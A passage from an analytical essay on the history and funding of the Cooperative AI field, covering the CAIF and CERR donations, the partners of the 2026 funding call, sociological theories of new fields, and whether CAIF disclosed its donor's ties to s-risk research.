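If the name attracted later funders, we would expect other donors to appear fairly soon after 2021, to talk about cooperation when explaining their gifts, and to fund most of the work the name covers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) strategy included helping funders see how cooperative AI related to their own priorities, but nearly all its income until the end of 2024 came from CERR under its later names. In 2024 CAIF received only £8,165 in non-grant income, mostly for events, and the Charity Commission lists no government income for any year. CAIF was still looking for other donors in 2026.

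The partners who joined CAIF's $10 million call in June 2026 gave other reasons. Schmidt Sciences linked the call to its existing programmes on trustworthy AI and AI agents, and ARIA linked it to its own programme on trust between agents. The call's title refers to "AI safety", and its text uses "Cooperative AI" only in the foundation's name.

The list of topics that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners refused to fund is even better evidence. They excluded:

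- work meant mainly to improve the general cooperative capabilities of AI agents, unless it has a clear safety purpose
- ways of making individual agents more cooperative, if researchers test the agents only alone or in pairs
- AI that helps people negotiate, mediate disputes or run democratic institutions

All of these topics belong to Cooperative AI as Dafoe and colleagues defined it. Funders drawn in by the name would probably not have excluded so much of what it covers. The partners did not want to fund these topics here, but they may still have thought them important, since they explained that people were pursuing some of them through other channels.

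### Four other explanations

Other explanations account for most of what happened, though none of them accounts for all of it.

| Explanation | What it explains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **CERR already shared the concern with s-risks** | The first $15 million and the money for Conitzer's laboratory | DeepMind's researchers had their own reasons to study cooperation, and so did the funders of 2026 |
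| **Dafoe and DeepMind's researchers developed the programme separately** | The breadth of the programme, the 2020 workshop and DeepMind's continuing prominence | The programme came without a large budget, and someone else had to provide one |
| **Established researchers gave the field standing** | The commentary in *Nature* and the interest from universities | Their standing had brought in almost no other donors by the end of 2024 |
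| **The spread of AI agents made the problem visible** | The new funders of 2026 and their focus on agents with different owners | In 2020 and 2021, when the field got its name and first money, such agents were still rare |

CERR's close ties to the people it funded were not unusual. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, describes philanthropy on extreme AI risks as a project led by a small elite with close relationships to major donors. It gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor. Where donors and researchers know one another this well, a donor is less likely to choose a project for its name.

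The name's effect is harder to separate from the standing of the people who used it. Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield and Conitzer helped organise the first Cooperative AI workshop, so the field never had the name without their reputations. A fair comparison would need an equally well-known group that promoted the same programme under a dull name, and there wasn't one.

Google DeepMind's behaviour gives some support to the idea that the spread of agents, and not just the new name, brought in the money. The company had known about the field from the beginning, and the name hadn't changed since, but it became a partner in a large fund only in 2026, after the technology had changed. It explained then that interactions between agents were becoming too complex for existing safety models.

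Interest in AI agents doesn't explain why these funders chose CAIF as a partner. By 2026 CAIF had a research staff, a network of grantees and a long report on the risks that worried the funders, and CERR had paid for nearly all of it. So CERR's early money helped bring in the later money, even if the name did little directly.

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes a similar case in bioethics. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on centres, workshops and visiting scholars. Doctors were neglecting medical ethics, while scandals and new treatments such as heart transplants were creating a demand for it. When government commissions and courts later needed experts, the bioethicists were ready. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and were lucky that these had such a large effect. CAIF also used the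 obvious methods, and it may have been similarly lucky that AI agents arrived sooner than it had expected.

### What research on new fields predicts

Sociological theories about why some new fields succeed can be checked against this case. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) offered four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main trends in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as money and jobs, if it has places where members can meet possible recruits, and if members present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of their audience.

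If the proposition about presentation is right, CAIF should have gained new audiences when it changed how it described the subject. It seems to have done so, but with the term "multi-agent risk", which may have helped it more with governments and large funders than "Cooperative AI" did. In 2024 CAIF took part in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for its AI Act and presented a shortened draft of its report on multi-agent risks. CAIF reports that later versions of the code included most of its additions on the subject. The funders of 2026 also responded to a description in terms of risk. But AI agents were becoming more common during the same years, which would have made any description of the problem more persuasive.

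The theory fits Cooperative AI less well in another respect. Frickel and Gross, as quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance" from other scholars. Cooperative AI met little resistance. Well-known researchers launched it, and *Nature* published their case for it within five months. S-risk research fits the definition much better.

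The same blog post objects that Frickel and Gross list conditions that favour success without examining how those conditions worked in particular cases. That is a problem here because all four conditions were present. Dafoe and colleagues were dissatisfied with their field's attention to games of pure conflict, CERR provided money, workshops and summer schools provided recruits, and "cooperation" was an appealing description. The theory doesn't show which of these mattered most. Frickel admitted a related limit in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, saying that a study of a single movement cannot establish what is true of movements in general.

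In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013), Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß use "umbrella term" for a name, such as "nanotechnology", that covers many kinds of research and connects them to something society wants. In the 1990s many scientists who worked at the nanoscale were content to call their subject materials science or chemistry. After President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative in 2000, scientists began to use the word more in their funding proposals, and institutes added it to their names. Eighteen nanotechnology journals had started by 1998, and 165 had by 2010.

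Rip and Voß found that an umbrella term first gives researchers money and freedom, and that funders later press them for useful results. If Cooperative AI is an umbrella term, its funders should have become more demanding over time, and they have. CAIF's early grants included basic research on how people judge whether someone is helping or hindering others. After 2024 it described more precisely what it wanted to fund. In 2026 CAIF and its partners excluded "toy systems", such as simple auctions and small repeated games, unless researchers had a convincing way to extend the results to realistic AI agents. CLR's early experiments and much of the theory of safe Pareto improvements used games of this kind. Part of the change is due to technology, though, because nobody could have asked for tests on capable language-model agents in 2021.

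Muehlhauser's case studies also include two fields that grew very slowly. One was cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. When nanotechnology became an official priority, mainstream researchers called Drexler's proposal science fiction and excluded it, although he had done much to popularise the word.

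The s-risk group could have met the same fate, since its ideas sounded equally strange. Muehlhauser's account predicts that it would do better if it put technical work before publicity and treated neighbouring researchers as allies. The group did both from about 2019, and it was not shut out. Jesse Clifton is now a trustee of CAIF, and the funders of 2026 cited Clifton's agenda. However, on this account, the group's behaviour explains its success, rather than the field's name. Muehlhauser was also very unsure that bad manners had held back the two slow fields, because their central ideas may not work.

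### Was the broad framing honest?

"Cooperation" is a good word for a coalition because hardly anyone opposes it. In *Steering with big words*, Bos, Walhout and colleagues studied how words like "sustainability" guide research. Nobody disputes such words, but people can interpret them in several ways. They let people work together without agreeing on why, but they can also hide their disagreements.

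The Cooperative AI framing is arguably honest coalition-building. In a March 2021 post, Clifton argued that even people who do not care about reducing suffering should want to prevent conflict between AI systems, since it could cause an existential catastrophe or waste resources that civilisation needs to reach its potential. The results of research on negotiation also don't depend on why a donor funded it.

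A critic could reply that people can share an aim without finding it equally important. Clifton acknowledged in the same post that work on catastrophic conflict is "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", meaning for people who care most about preventing very bad outcomes. Someone who cares more about what AI could do for democracy might reasonably want to know this before giving the foundation their time and reputation. They might also suspect that the donor's priorities would influence what the foundation funds.

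CAIF's grants give little support to the suspicion that a hidden concern with threats was directing the programme. Only about 4% of the grant money in its published summaries went to projects mainly about coercion or spite, and one would expect a much larger share if the suspicion were right.

How much participants could have known depended on when they joined and where they looked:

- **March 2021:** Clifton's post opened with CLR's aim of reducing s-risks.
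- **May 2021:** CAIF named CERR as its funder, but neither of them mentioned s-risks.
- **CLR's review of 2021:** CLR disclosed that it had advised CERR on the $15 million and was helping to set up CAIF.
- **GovAI's review of 2021:** Dafoe's research centre thanked CERR by name. GovAI later removed another donor from the text because that donor wanted to remain anonymous, but it kept CERR.

The s-risk group published its motive and, somewhat later, its part in creating the foundation. CERR doesn't seem to have tried to hide either. But academics dealt mainly with CAIF, whose pages named its donor without mentioning the donor's ties to s-risk research. To discover those ties, they would have had to look up CERR's board or read CLR's website. CLR's review also came too late to inform anyone who had agreed to join at the launch.

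Dafoe, Graepel and Conitzer almost certainly knew about CERR's interest in s-risks, since each wrote a paper with s-risk researchers. Hadfield, Horvitz and Dario Amodei do not seem to have said publicly what they knew about it. Hadfield has given a different reason for supporting the field. When CAIF announced its first chief executive in September 2026, Fernández Ashman quoted Hadfield as saying that cooperative AI was becoming more urgent as frontier systems became more powerful. No trustee or grantee appears to have complained of being misled, but any who never learned of the connection could not have complained about it.

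"Concealment" is therefore too strong a word, though CAIF was less open than it could have been. The communication guidelines the s-risk group followed did not require this silence, because they covered pessimism and vivid descriptions of suffering, not funding sources. CAIF could have met most of the objection by saying on its website that its main donor also supported research on preventing extreme suffering. Contest entrants and summer school students would have had little reason to care, but the trustees had more reason to, since they were lending the foundation their reputations and would be responsible for its decisions.
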